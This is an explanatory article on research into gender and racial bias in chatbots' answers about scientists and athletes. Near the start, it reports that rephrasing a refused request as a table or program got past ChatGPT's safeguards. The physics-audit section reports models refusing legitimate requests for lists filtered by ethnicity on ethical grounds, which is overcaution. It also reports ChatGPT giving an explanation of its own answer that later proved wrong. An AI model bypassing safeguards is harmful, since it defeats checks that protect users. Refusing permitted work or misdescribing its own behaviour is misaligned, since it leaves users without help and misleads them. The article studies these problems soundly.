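# Gender and racial bias in chatbot answers about professionals and athletes, and how far filtering and tuning reduce it

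## What bias in a chatbot's answers means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts until the model predicts well how a text continues. People ask chatbots who the leading physicists are, who won a match and what salary to ask for. Researchers have found that gender and race can affect the answers even when irrelevant to the request, and they call this bias. The word covers several different findings, and two early cases help show the differences.

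### Two early cases

On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a series of its answers on Twitter. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) records the wording of the best-known prompt, which asked for a Python function "to check if someone would be a good scientist", given the person's race and gender. ChatGPT wrote a function that accepted white men and rejected everyone else. At the time, ChatGPT refused a plain request for a racist joke, but Piantadosi told The Daily Beast that asking for a table or a program easily got around the safeguards (*OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism*, 2022).

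OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that users press the "thumbs down" button on such answers. Piantadosi objected that this left the repair to users, when the architecture, training data and goals needed a serious look. Alba (2022) reported both remarks for Bloomberg in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, and added that OpenAI had since changed ChatGPT's reply to say that it was "not appropriate to use a person's race or gender as a determinant". (Alba described the original program as accepting "White or Asian men". Piantadosi had posted several differing outputs, which may explain the difference.) Borji put the same prompt to the version of 30 January 2023 and received a similar answer, that race and gender have no bearing on scientific ability. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published that February, OpenAI promised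 work on "both glaring and subtle biases" but did not mention the scientist program.

The second case comes from *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023), which tested four models on sentences about pairs of occupations. One example was "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and the models were asked who was late. Grammatically, "she" could be either person. A model's choice might have a cause other than gender bias. It might tend to pick the subject of the sentence, or treat nurses as more likely to have to explain themselves to doctors. The researchers therefore wrote each sentence four ways, swapping the two occupations and swapping "he" and "she". Across the four versions, a model that always picks the subject gives a different pattern of answers from one that matches pronouns to stereotypes.

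Each model gave 180 answers, from 15 sentence frames in four versions, each run three times. The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". They pointed out the ambiguity in only 5% of answers. When the researchers added names ("Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse"), the models matched the pronoun to the name 97 to 99% of the time, even when this went against the stereotype. The models could parse the sentences well enough, and relied on the stereotype when nothing else showed whom the pronoun referred to.

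Those models date from 2023. The closest comparison for later ones comes from WinoBias, an older set of similar sentences, except that grammar or common sense settles the answer. The usual score is a model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer goes against it. According to Kotek and colleagues, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found in 2023 that GPT-4 was wrong on 8% of the stereotypical items and 26% of the others, a gap of 18 points. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on five freely downloadable models released in 2024 and 2025 and found gaps from 6.7 to 29.2 points. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the gap shrank as the models got larger, from 20.0 points in the smallest version tested to 6.7 in the largest. Grammatical errors typical of English learners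 tended to widen the gap. All five models are much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026, so the figures show that the problem persisted after 2023 but not how large it is in the products most people use.

### How a company makes a chatbot

Chatbots are built in stages, and what might remove a bias depends on the stage at which it enters. The longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and often apply a data filter, which is a rule or classifier that discards some of it. They then train the model to predict the next word in sentences such as OpenAI's example, "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Over billions of sentences the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, and also, in OpenAI's words, "some of the biases present in those billions of sentences". The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't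 particularly inclined to be helpful. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as a web page might. Developers save copies of the model during pretraining, called checkpoints, which researchers can test to see when a bias appears.

Post-training, or tuning, turns the base model into a chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better. One form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these judgements to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a scoring model.

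OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not write detailed instructions for every request because it could not predict everything users would ask. Its reviewers followed written guidelines to rate possible answers to a range of examples, and the model had to generalise from those ratings. A model trained this way can learn to decline an offensive question in plain English but not the same question posed as a programming exercise, which is the gap Piantadosi found.

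A company can also add an output filter, which blocks or replaces the model's answer before the user sees it. When ChatGPT's reply about good scientists changed, outsiders could not tell from the new text alone whether OpenAI had altered the model or added a filter.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the chatbot's software usually picks one of the likelier words at random. A chatbot can therefore answer the same request differently each time, which matters when measuring its bias.

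### Stereotypes, default assumptions and disparities

The scientist program and most of the answers about doctors and nurses contained a stereotype, a trait or role attributed to people because of their group. Stereotypes can be much milder than the one in Piantadosi's example. In GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, Jacqueline Rowe of the University of Edinburgh describes a test of 24 models in 30 languages, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the speaker's gender ("'I vacuumed the entire house,' she said"). The models linked women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. These associations were stronger in larger models than in smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern in the Qwen2.5 family on WinoBias. On sentences about women being weak or men being providers, however, the models were neutral or leaned toward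 the other gender.

Many recent chatbots can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this step can matter as much as a model's size. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models for indirect stereotyping with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude and from 0.41 to 0.13 for GPT, but hardly changed it for Gemini and Llama.

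A default assumption is the group a model assumes when a request doesn't name one. For example, a chatbot makes a default assumption if it is asked about "the football" and gives the men's results. Models also often assume a gender from an occupation, the reverse of the doctor-and-nurse sentences, which give a gender and leave the model to work out the occupation. *ProText* (2026), a test that uses longer passages, found that models added "she" to texts about a nurse and "he" to texts about a doctor when the original gave no gender. For a neutral term such as "healthcare worker", they assumed a man more often than a woman.

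Chatbots differ in which sex they assume by default, and not all of them assume male. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to assign a sex to the patients in written medical cases. ChatGPT chose female in 70% of cases and Gemini in 36%. All the models labelled every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male.

The bias a chatbot shows also depends on how the question is asked. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models that read images, using pictures in which the worker's gender was unclear. Most of the models avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the picture. When told to guess, all four called the hairdresser male 88 to 97% of the time, though 92% of American hairdressers are women. Forcing a guess can expose an association that users would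 seldom see in answers to ordinary requests.

A disparity is a difference in answers between groups when everything else in the request is the same. To find one, a researcher can send the same loan application twice, once from a man and once from a woman, and compare the decisions. OpenAI tested ChatGPT in a similar way by varying the user's name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the name had very little influence overall, though certain tasks showed some bias.

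A single model can score quite differently on these measures. Besides the pronoun test, Marcuzzi and colleagues had their five models give a benefit or opportunity to either a man or a woman. Four of the five favoured women, and the other was almost even. Mistral's model, which had a 16-point gap towards the stereotype on WinoBias, chose the woman about 69% of the time. Either result alone would mislead a reader about that model, so a claim that a model "is biased against women" needs to specify the task.

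### Harm in portrayal and harm in what people receive

Researchers distinguish representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed, from allocational harm, which comes from how opportunities and resources are distributed. The song lyrics that another early user drew from ChatGPT, in which a woman in a lab coat is probably there to clean the floor, are an example of representational harm because they stereotype women but don't deny anyone a job. Kotek and colleagues argue that such portrayals still do damage, because adults who encounter a stereotype may come to act on it and children learn early what others expect of them. They cite psychological research for this, but their own experiment did not measure any effect on readers.

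Allocational harm is easier to identify when someone acts on the answer. Rowe points to chatbots that summarise medical notes or help decide which patients should see a specialist, where a skewed answer can change a person's care. One definition, quoted in *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases*, counts people as harmed if an activity leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Few chatbot tests show harm in this sense. They measure the answers, so any effect on people's lives has to be inferred, which is easier for a hiring tool than for a poem.

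Some answers fall under both headings. A list of leading scholars portrays a field and can also affect who gets invited to speak.

### Population share or equal share

Whether a list is biased depends on what it is compared with. Suppose women make up 15% of a field and a chatbot names twenty leading people in it. Three women would match the field, and ten would be an even split. If the list has five women, one study could report that the chatbot favours women and another that it neglects them. The first study measures parity, which is how closely the mix in an answer matches the mix in a reference population. The second measures diversity, which depends only on how evenly the answer is spread over groups.

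The argument for population share is that a list that is half women gives a false impression of a field where most workers are men. Kotek and colleagues reply that women are scarce in some professions because barriers once kept them out, and that a machine that repeats this imbalance helps prolong it. They also had evidence that the models of 2023 were doing more than repeating employment statistics. With the pronoun "he", the models' choices correlated at 0.67 with people's beliefs about which jobs are male and at 0.50 with actual American employment figures. With "she", the two correlations were close, at 0.49 and 0.46, but the models placed women in stereotypically female jobs more often than either people's beliefs or the employment figures would predict.

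Both measures require further choices. The population could be everyone with a physics degree, or only professors or prizewinners, and the share of women differs between these groups. An equal share depends on how many categories the researcher counts. It is half each for two genders, but could be a quarter or a sixth each for race. Some results do not depend on these choices. For example, a model that assumes nine in ten hairdressers are men is wrong by both measures.

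The issue takes a different form in judgements about individuals. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used a question about whether a man or a woman is more likely to be a doctor when both have performed surgery. Someone who reasons from the share of doctors who are men might pick the man, while someone who insists on equal treatment will say they are equally likely. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because almost everyone who performs surgery is a doctor, and so the share of doctors who are men should barely change the estimate.

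### What a single answer can establish

Piantadosi's screenshots proved that ChatGPT could produce a racist and sexist program from a short prompt, but not how often it did so. In his thread, posted as @spiantado (2022), he called the results typical but added that the output was "sometimes different, a variant, or even the opposite". He had not kept repeating prompts until something shocking appeared. However, when ChatGPT refused, he told it to retry or changed the wording, and he didn't report how many times it refused. Other people's screenshots are even weaker evidence, because users share the startling answers and not the dull ones.

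To estimate how often a chatbot gives biased answers, a researcher has to fix the wording of the request in advance, send it many times in fresh sessions and count every reply, including refusals. A small number of replies can mislead by chance. If women are 15% of a field and a chatbot drew ten names from it at random, about one list in five would contain no women, so a single all-male list is poor evidence of bias. Even after a hundred replies in a row with no sign of bias, the true rate of biased replies could still be about 3%.

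Biased answers can matter even when they are rare. In an interview with The Story Exchange, Piantadosi compared chatbots to a self-driving car that stays on the road 99.9% of the time, which few people would want to ride in. ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its release. If each had asked one question, a failure rate of one in a thousand would have produced more than a thousand bad answers.

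## Which researchers chatbots recommend

Chatbots' lists of researchers are well suited to bias audits because anyone can check the names against publication databases, which record who works in a field. Lisette Espín-Noboa, of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, has worked on three such audits with different colleagues, all titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*. She told Computer Weekly that she and her colleagues began the work to find out how much information language models held about people and "if they were biased towards men or not".

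### Physicists named by six models

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four were versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, and the others were Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. All six came out between December 2023 and July 2024, so these results are now history. For a month from 9 December 2024, the researchers sent each model the same requests three times a day. Every request asked for leading physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). There were five tasks:

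- the 5 or the 100 most influential experts;
- experts in condensed matter and materials physics, the largest APS field, where 14% of authors are women, or in physics education research, the smallest, where 32% are;
- physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s;
- early-career or senior physicists;
- "statistical twins", meaning physicists with a similar record to a given person. Some of the people given were real physicists. Others were politicians, television characters or invented names, to see whether the models would object.

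The researchers looked up each name in the APS records, which cover 468,090 authors from 1893 to 2020, and used software to guess gender and ethnicity from the names.

The models' recommendations had roughly the same gender mix as the records, which are mostly of men. Most models gave men a somewhat larger share than the records do and women a slightly larger one, because fewer of the recommended people had neutral names, which both men and women use. When asked for the top five, four of the six models named only men. A list that short can easily be all male by chance. Repeating the request for a month adds little evidence, because the study used settings that made the models give their most likely answer, and four of the models returned the same five names every time.

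The ethnic differences were clearer. All six models under-represented scholars with Asian names, the largest group in the APS records, and over-represented White scholars, the second largest. Most models also slightly over-represented Latino and Black scholars. Physicists based in the United States make up 30% of the APS population but were more than half of the recommendations in every task.

The models also favoured people who were already prominent. On average, the recommended physicists ranked at or above the 70th percentile for publications and citations. Nearly half of Gemma's recommendations were Nobel laureates. The user's request explains some of this, since "most influential" implies a long record.

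Most models named real APS authors more than 80% of the time when asked for top experts, or for scientists from a particular field or period. They did worse when asked for scientists at a given career stage or for "twins" of a scientist. They also often failed to meet the conditions in the request. Fewer than three-quarters of the scientists they recommended had been active in the decade requested. When asked for scientists in a field, the models also had to cite a paper by each person. The best model on this test, the larger Llama 3, gave a real author with a matching paper in the right field 28% of the time for condensed matter, and never for physics education. Gemma cited the same non-existent paper for every name it gave in physics education.

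The twins task showed that the models used names as cues. All the Llama models returned Latino names when asked for twins of a little-known physicist with a Spanish name. The larger Llama 3.1 offered women of colour in influential positions when asked for a physicist similar to Kamala Harris. Only Gemma declined, and asked for a clearer definition of "twin".

### Scoring a list for parity and diversity

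Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in the second *Whose Name Comes Up?*, turned comparisons like these into scores between 0 and 1. To calculate parity, take the difference between each group's share of the list (p) and its share of the reference population (q), ignoring the sign. Add up the differences, halve the total and subtract it from one:

parity = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

The halving is there because every place too many for one group is a place too few for another. Diversity is the entropy of the list, which measures how hard it is to guess the group of a name picked at random, divided by the highest value possible for that number of groups (K):

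diversity = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) ÷ log K

An empty group adds zero to the sum. If the reference population is 85% men and 15% women, lists of 100 people score as follows.

| List | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 0.85 | 0 |
| 90 men, 10 women | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 85 men, 15 women | 1 | 0.61 |
| 80 men, 20 women | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 50 men, 50 women | 0.65 | 1 |
| 100 women | 0.15 | 0 |

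For the list with 80 men, each share is off by 0.05, so the differences add up to 0.10 and parity is 0.95. The list with 90 men has the same parity but has too few women instead of too many, so you can't tell from a parity score which group the model favours. An all-male list also scores well above an even one, which someone who wants balanced lists would find perverse.

### Twenty-two newer models

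Espín-Noboa and Méndez gave the same five tasks to 22 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama 4, Qwen3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They queried 20 of them twice a day for 31 days, from 19 December 2025 to 18 January 2026. They queried the other two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, for ten days in October 2025 because they had limited credit. All 22 models are older than the leading chatbots of late 2026.

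The share of recommended people who matched a real APS author ranged from 63% for one of the Qwen3 models to 93% for DeepSeek's V3.1. Gender parity ranged from 0.54 to 0.70 and ethnic parity from 0.54 to 0.72, with DeepSeek's models highest on both and Llama models lowest. These scores can't be converted directly into the lists in the table, because the audit had a third label for neutral names and the software could not classify many of the APS authors. Models from the same company tended to have similar parity and diversity scores, even when they differed a lot in size.

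Parity was much lower for prominence. The researchers sorted APS authors into four bands by citations, from the bottom half to the top 5%, and no model scored above 0.44 for matching the distribution of authors across those bands. The bands differ from the gender labels in number and size, so the two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable.

The early-career task shows most clearly that more diverse lists can be less accurate. The models' early-career lists had a gender diversity of 0.87, against 0.64 for senior physicists. However, only 73% of the early-career names matched a real APS author, compared with 90% of the senior names, and only 15% had the short publishing record requested, while 80% of the senior names had a long enough one. The APS records exaggerate this gap somewhat because they end in 2020, so a physicist who began publishing in APS journals in 2021 would count as an error.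 Even so, a user who wants junior speakers for a conference panel would get mostly the wrong people.

### Asking for women, adding randomness and searching the web

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the request or the settings. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried three such changes.

The simplest method was to specify who should be on the list. The researchers added conditions to the request for 100 experts, asking for equal numbers by gender or ethnicity, for one group only, for people with more or fewer than 1,000 citations, or just for a diverse list. Asking for gender balance raised gender diversity but barely changed gender parity. This can happen when a list goes from too few women to too many, as the rows for 10 and 20 women in the table show. The balanced lists also had more names that did not match an APS author.

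Requests for only women lowered accuracy further, while requests for only men left it high. Among the requests for a single ethnic group, those for Black physicists lowered accuracy most. General requests for diversity reliably increased only gender diversity, and often made the list less accurate.

These conditions also led to more refusals, often on ethical grounds. One model declined to list physicists with "perceived white names", citing racial bias. In 2022, by contrast, ChatGPT wrote the "good scientist" program without objecting on such grounds. A second model refused to pick out Black names and called the request racial profiling, though a user might well make it to find people whom other lists had missed.

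Parity is a poor test of some of these requests. If a user asks for 100 women and gets them, parity falls to 0.15 in the example above, although the model has done what the user wanted. The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem, but a scientist counts as real only if the APS records contain a matching name, so a woman who publishes only in other journals looks the same as an invented one.

The second change was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The names then varied more from one answer to the next, but gender and ethnic diversity stayed about the same, as did parity. At higher temperatures, most models also gave more unusable answers and more names that matched nobody.

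The third was web search, which the researchers could test only on the two Gemini models. Both already named real physicists about 90% of the time, and search improved this slightly at best. Gender and ethnic diversity fell. Parity dropped when the models were asked for 100 experts but hardly changed on most other tasks, a weaker effect than the paper's abstract suggests. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suspect that search favours people with a strong web presence, who tend to be senior or based in developed countries. Combining search with a request for a diverse list raised diversity and parity less than the request alone did, and lowered accuracy more than search alone did.

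None of the three changes improved accuracy and parity together. The most likely reason is that a model can list people accurately only if its training data contains enough about them, and that data contains most about people who are already famous. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. It tested how well GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 100,000 physicists. Recognition rose strongly with citations, and the models under-recognised women and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America. A model asked for more women therefore has less information to draw on and makes more mistakes. Changing the temperature affects how the model uses its information but doesn't add any. Search does add information, but mostly about people who are already easy to find.

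DeepSeek's models were at or near the top on both gender parity and accuracy, so the two don't always conflict. Choosing a different model can sometimes help where changing the request does not. It is unclear from this comparison why some models do better, because they differ in training data, tuning and size at the same time.

### Who is asking, and from where

The third *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 43 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommend different researchers depending on who is asking and from which country. Each request began by giving the model a role, either a PhD student seeking an adviser or a director seeking someone to hire, in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. It then asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in one of six disciplines. With versions in English, German and Spanish,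 there were 2,160 different requests. The researchers sent each request to every model ten times, for a total of 928,800 queries, and checked the names against records of 6.7 million scholars.

They then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from each part of the request. Language and role explained almost none of it. Location explained 24% of the variation in ethnic diversity and 10% in ethnic parity, but only 2% in gender parity. The choice of model explained 4% of the variation in gender parity and 7% in ethnic parity, but it mattered much more for whether the answer was usable.

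Requests from Japan produced the least ethnically diverse lists. The share of recommended people who actually worked in the requested country was about 18 percentage points higher for Japan than for Germany, and about 30 points lower for Ecuador than for Germany. The low diversity for Japan is hard to call a bias, since a student there will often want an adviser in Japan. This preference lowers the model's parity score because the reference population is not limited to one country. The lower accuracy for Ecuador is a clearer disadvantage, since a student there gets fewer usable suggestions.

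The length of the list explained 16% of the variation in gender parity, more than any other factor, but this is mostly a result of how parity is calculated. In the population that is 85% men, a list of one scores 0.85 if it names a man and 0.15 if it names a woman. Only a longer list can come close to the population's proportions. Longer lists were also less accurate. When the researchers asked for ten people instead of one, the share working in the right discipline fell by about 42 percentage points. The people recommended matched the requested career stage about 33 points more often when the request was for senior professors than when it was for junior ones, which fits the two earlier audits.

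Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues also added up each model's parity scores for gender, ethnicity, publications and citations. Even the models that did well on both parity and technical quality reached only 2.2 to 2.4 out of 4. Models with better technical scores had slightly higher parity on average, but the correlation (0.29) was not statistically significant.

### Why other studies disagree

Not every study has found a bias of this kind. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. The gender mix of the recommended scholars was almost identical to that of the researchers' own benchmark list, which was mostly men. GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer White scholars than the benchmark, and all three models named slightly more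 people from developing countries, but these differences were not significant either.

Much of the disagreement between Tian and colleagues and Barolo and colleagues comes from their different benchmarks. Tian and colleagues compared chatbot recommendations with a list of researchers ranked by citations and then screened by hand, while Barolo and colleagues used everyone who had published in an APS journal. If women are 15% of a field but 5% of its most cited members, a chatbot's list with 5% women would match the first kind of benchmark and fall well short of the second, and both findings would be correct. If women get fewer citations than their work deserves, the benchmark of Tian and colleagues already contains that bias, so their test can't detect it.

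Their finding is also less firm than it looks, because a test on short lists detects only large differences. If the benchmark for one area had eight women among 50 scholars and a model named only three, the study's type of test, chi-square, would not find the difference significant at the usual 5% level. The models also did the task poorly, with only 20% of Claude's recommended papers, 15% of GPT-4o's and 3% of GLM's counted as correct. The paper's suggestion that training to reduce bias may explain the results is a guess, since the study did not look at training.

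Artificial intelligence is also a younger field than physics and has a different mix of people, so even identical methods might have produced different results.

Other studies give the model a set of authors to choose from or judge, so they don't test what it remembers. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Jiangen He had models select references from pools of candidates with invented author names, and found that they preferred papers attributed to men. Because the authors were invented, the models couldn't have read more about the men, so the names themselves must have affected the choice. A model could favor men's names in this task and still match a field's gender mix when it lists famous people from memory, so this result doesn't contradict that of Tian and colleagues.

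Peer review, in which experts judge a paper before publication, allows an even tighter comparison. Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for the same manuscript, changing only the author's details. They combined 40 invented names, 4 institutions and 10 fields, and ran each combination 50 times with each of five prompts. Another 2,500 reviews with the author hidden brought the total to 402,500 responses. Because the manuscript stayed the same, its quality could not explain any difference in how the model treated authors.

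Their main finding was that prestige swayed the model's judgement. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) notes a similar pattern in Barolo and colleagues' results, where models preferred senior, highly cited physicists. It also cites Algaba and colleagues (2025), who found that models generating references favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do. If fewer women and members of some ethnic groups hold posts at famous institutions, a preference for prestige can disadvantage them even when the model doesn't react to gender or race. An experiment that varies the name and the institution independently can distinguish a preference for prestige from a reaction to gender or race, which a list of recommended names can't do.

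### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

All three *Whose Name Comes Up?* audits and the study by Tian and colleagues used software to guess people's gender and ethnicity from their names. To test this method, Barolo and colleagues had people look up 460 APS authors online. The gender program correctly identified 98% of the women and 90% of the men.

The ethnicity software was never wrong in this sample when it gave a label, but it often gave none. It recognised 99% of Asian authors but only 65% of White, 69% of Latino and 63% of Black authors. In a population that was half White and half Asian, 60% of the people it labelled would therefore be Asian. The same software classified both the recommended physicists and the APS authors, so the errors partly cancel out. The shortage of Asian names in the models' lists is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Tian and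 colleagues similarly found that different programs agreed fully on gender once ambiguous names were excluded, but much less on race.

Matching names to records can itself cause errors. If several physicists share a name, Espín-Noboa and Méndez count a recommendation as real when any one of them is in the database, so an invented person with a common name can pass as a real one. Databases also sometimes merge the records of people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues note that this happens especially often with Asian names, and suggest it as one reason the scholars recommended for Japan appeared unusually productive, since a merged record credits one person with two people's papers.

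The labels also follow American census categories, which fit much of the world badly, and they can't show how people describe themselves. Espín-Noboa and Méndez acknowledge this and say they measure perceived gender and ethnicity. Someone reading a list of unfamiliar names usually has only that perception to rely on.

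## What chatbots say about footballers and other athletes

In most sports, men and women compete separately, so a question that doesn't specify gender can have two right answers. The answer a chatbot gives shows which gender it defaults to. Official results also record who won, so researchers don't have to guess anyone's gender from a name or argue over who counts as influential, as they did with physicists.

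### Who has scored the most international goals?

The best-known example is the question of who has scored the most international goals in football, which has only one right answer. Christine Sinclair scored 190 goals for Canada in 331 appearances, and AP's *Sinclair ends her storied 23-year career with the Canadian women* calls her the top international scorer among both women and men. Cristiano Ronaldo, who holds the men's record, retired from international football in November 2026 with 146 goals for Portugal, according to UEFA, European football's governing body.

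In January 2023 Rebecca Sowden, a former New Zealand international, and several partners launched a campaign called Correct the Internet, because search engines named Ronaldo when asked who had scored the most international goals. In Women in Football's *Correct the Internet* (2023), Sowden counted six women, besides the record holder, who had scored more than he had by then. She first noticed the problem when she searched for the finals of the women's Australian rules league and got men's results, even though she had specified the women's league and the men's season was over. *The internet has erased women's sport* (Casey, 2023) gave further examples, including search results that named Chris Wood, with 33 goals, as New Zealand's top scorer, when Amber Hearn had 54. The campaign offered a tool for sending corrections to the search companies, and Sowden warned that ChatGPT and similar systems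 would draw on the same sources.

That July, Google announced that it was improving its handling of "gender-ambiguous queries" such as "German national soccer team", for example by making it easier to switch between men's and women's tournaments (Wood, 2023, *How we're making it easier to find results on women's sports*). Wood added that the web has more content about men's sport, so Google would still get some searches wrong. In March 2026, Guragain wrote in *When Google is confident and still incomplete* that Google still usually answered the goals question with Ronaldo, and that Sinclair often appeared several scrolls further down.

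The evidence on chatbots is only anecdotal. In *A chat with ChatGPT raises issue of concern about social bias*, the Canadian columnist David Johnson (2025) asked ChatGPT for the top international goalscorer of all time. ChatGPT named Ronaldo, with 123 goals. When Johnson asked about Sinclair, it gave her total as 190 and called this the record for "a female player", though it had not called Ronaldo's a men's record. It named Sinclair as the top scorer only after Johnson told it to compare the two. Two days later he asked again from the same account, specifying "statistical facts alone", and ChatGPT repeated its original answer about Ronaldo word for word.

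ChatGPT's explanation to Johnson was that it had followed the convention of reporting men's and women's sport separately. This is weak evidence of why it answered as it did, because a model's explanation of its own answer is also generated text. ChatGPT had also predicted that it would name Sinclair if Johnson asked again in a month, which proved wrong within two days.

A year later, *Default Assumptions*, a post by kaustubhdub on a forum run by the software company ServiceNow, reported that an AI assistant had also answered Ronaldo. When asked about the first Indian to take 100 wickets in T20 cricket, the assistant again named a man, although the bowler Deepti Sharma reached 100 in international matches before any Indian man. That example is less convincing because the question didn't mention international matches, and if club matches count, the right answer may well be a man.

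No one appears to have published a systematic test of the goals question, so it is unclear how often chatbots gave the wrong answer in 2025 and 2026. Searching the web might not prevent the mistake, because a chatbot could rely on a page like UEFA's list of "all-time international goalscorers", which starts with Ronaldo and doesn't have "men's" in its heading.

A chatbot could say that Ronaldo holds the men's record and Sinclair the overall one, which would serve everyone and add only a few words. Johnson's conversation shows that ChatGPT had both numbers available. A possible defence of the answer is that most people who ask probably have men's football in mind.

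### An experiment with Olympic results

*Sports and Women's Sports* (Laura Biester, 2025) tested on a larger scale whether models know women's results but give the men's anyway. Biester used 169 pairs of men's and women's Olympic events from 1988 to 2021, all for teams of three or more. She asked six models who had won the medals, first stating the gender ("the Women's Rowing Coxed Eights event") and then leaving it out. Three students marked which countries each answer credited with medals and whether it mentioned men or women. Two of them checked every answer and settled any disagreements together.

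Biester tested two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's models. She queried the OpenAI models in September 2024, so her results come from a generation of chatbots that companies have since replaced.

She measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when the model leaves out medallists or names wrong ones. If three countries won medals and the model names three, F1 is the share it gets right, in any order. She then calculated three bias scores, which run from −1 to 1 (negative scores favour women, positive scores men).

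In the 2012 Olympic coxed eights, for example, Germany, Canada and Great Britain won the men's medals, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands won the women's.

The knowledge score is the average F1 for men's events minus the average F1 for women's events, using the questions that state the gender. Suppose a model gets all three medallists right for the men's race but names Romania instead of the Netherlands for the women's. Its F1 is 1 for the men's race and 0.67 for the women's, a difference of 0.33.

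The explicit score applies to questions that don't specify a gender and answers that say whether the medals listed are from the men's or women's event. An answer that lists only the men's medallists scores 1, one that lists only the women's scores −1, and one that lists both scores 0. "In the men's event, Germany won gold, Canada silver and Great Britain bronze" would score 1. It would still score 1 if the model mentioned that there was also a women's event but didn't list its medallists.

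Some answers to the same questions list medallists without mentioning gender, and the implicit score covers these. Biester compared each one with the men's and women's results. An answer listing only Germany, Canada and Great Britain matches the men's medallists perfectly (F1 of 1) and the women's only on Canada (F1 of 0.33), so it scores 0.67 (1 − 0.33). An answer listing only the three women's medallists would score −0.67.

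| Model | Accuracy (F1) | Knowledge | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The models were about equally accurate on men's and women's Olympic results. Four of the six did slightly better on women's events, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In physics, by contrast, requests for only women produced less accurate lists. Accuracy was probably similar for the Olympics because Olympic records cover men's and women's events in the same detail. That is not true of all writing about sport, so the finding might not carry over to club football.

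When the question left out the gender, all twelve scores leaned towards men, though not overwhelmingly. The explicit scores were significant for every model except the two Llamas, and most of the implicit scores were also significant. An explicit score is the share of answers with only men's medallists minus the share with only women's, counting only answers that mentioned gender. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.22, so its share of men-only answers was 22 percentage points higher than its share of women-only answers. The score doesn't show how many answers gave both.

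The implicit scores depend partly on how accurate a model is. The three most accurate models scored between 0.27 and 0.29, and the other three between 0.03 and 0.16. A model that names the wrong countries matches neither set of medallists, which pulls its score towards zero whichever event it had assumed. GPT-4o-mini's 0.03 may therefore reflect its mistakes more than even-handedness, especially as it had the highest explicit score.

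### Defaults that users can't see

Biester considers the implicit kind of bias potentially more harmful because users can't easily detect it. A user who wants the women's result can ask again if the answer includes the words "men's event", but one who reads only that Germany won the coxed eights has no reason to ask again and would need another source to discover the mistake. The models often listed the athletes' names too, but these could alert only readers who recognise the rowers or can tell their gender from their names.

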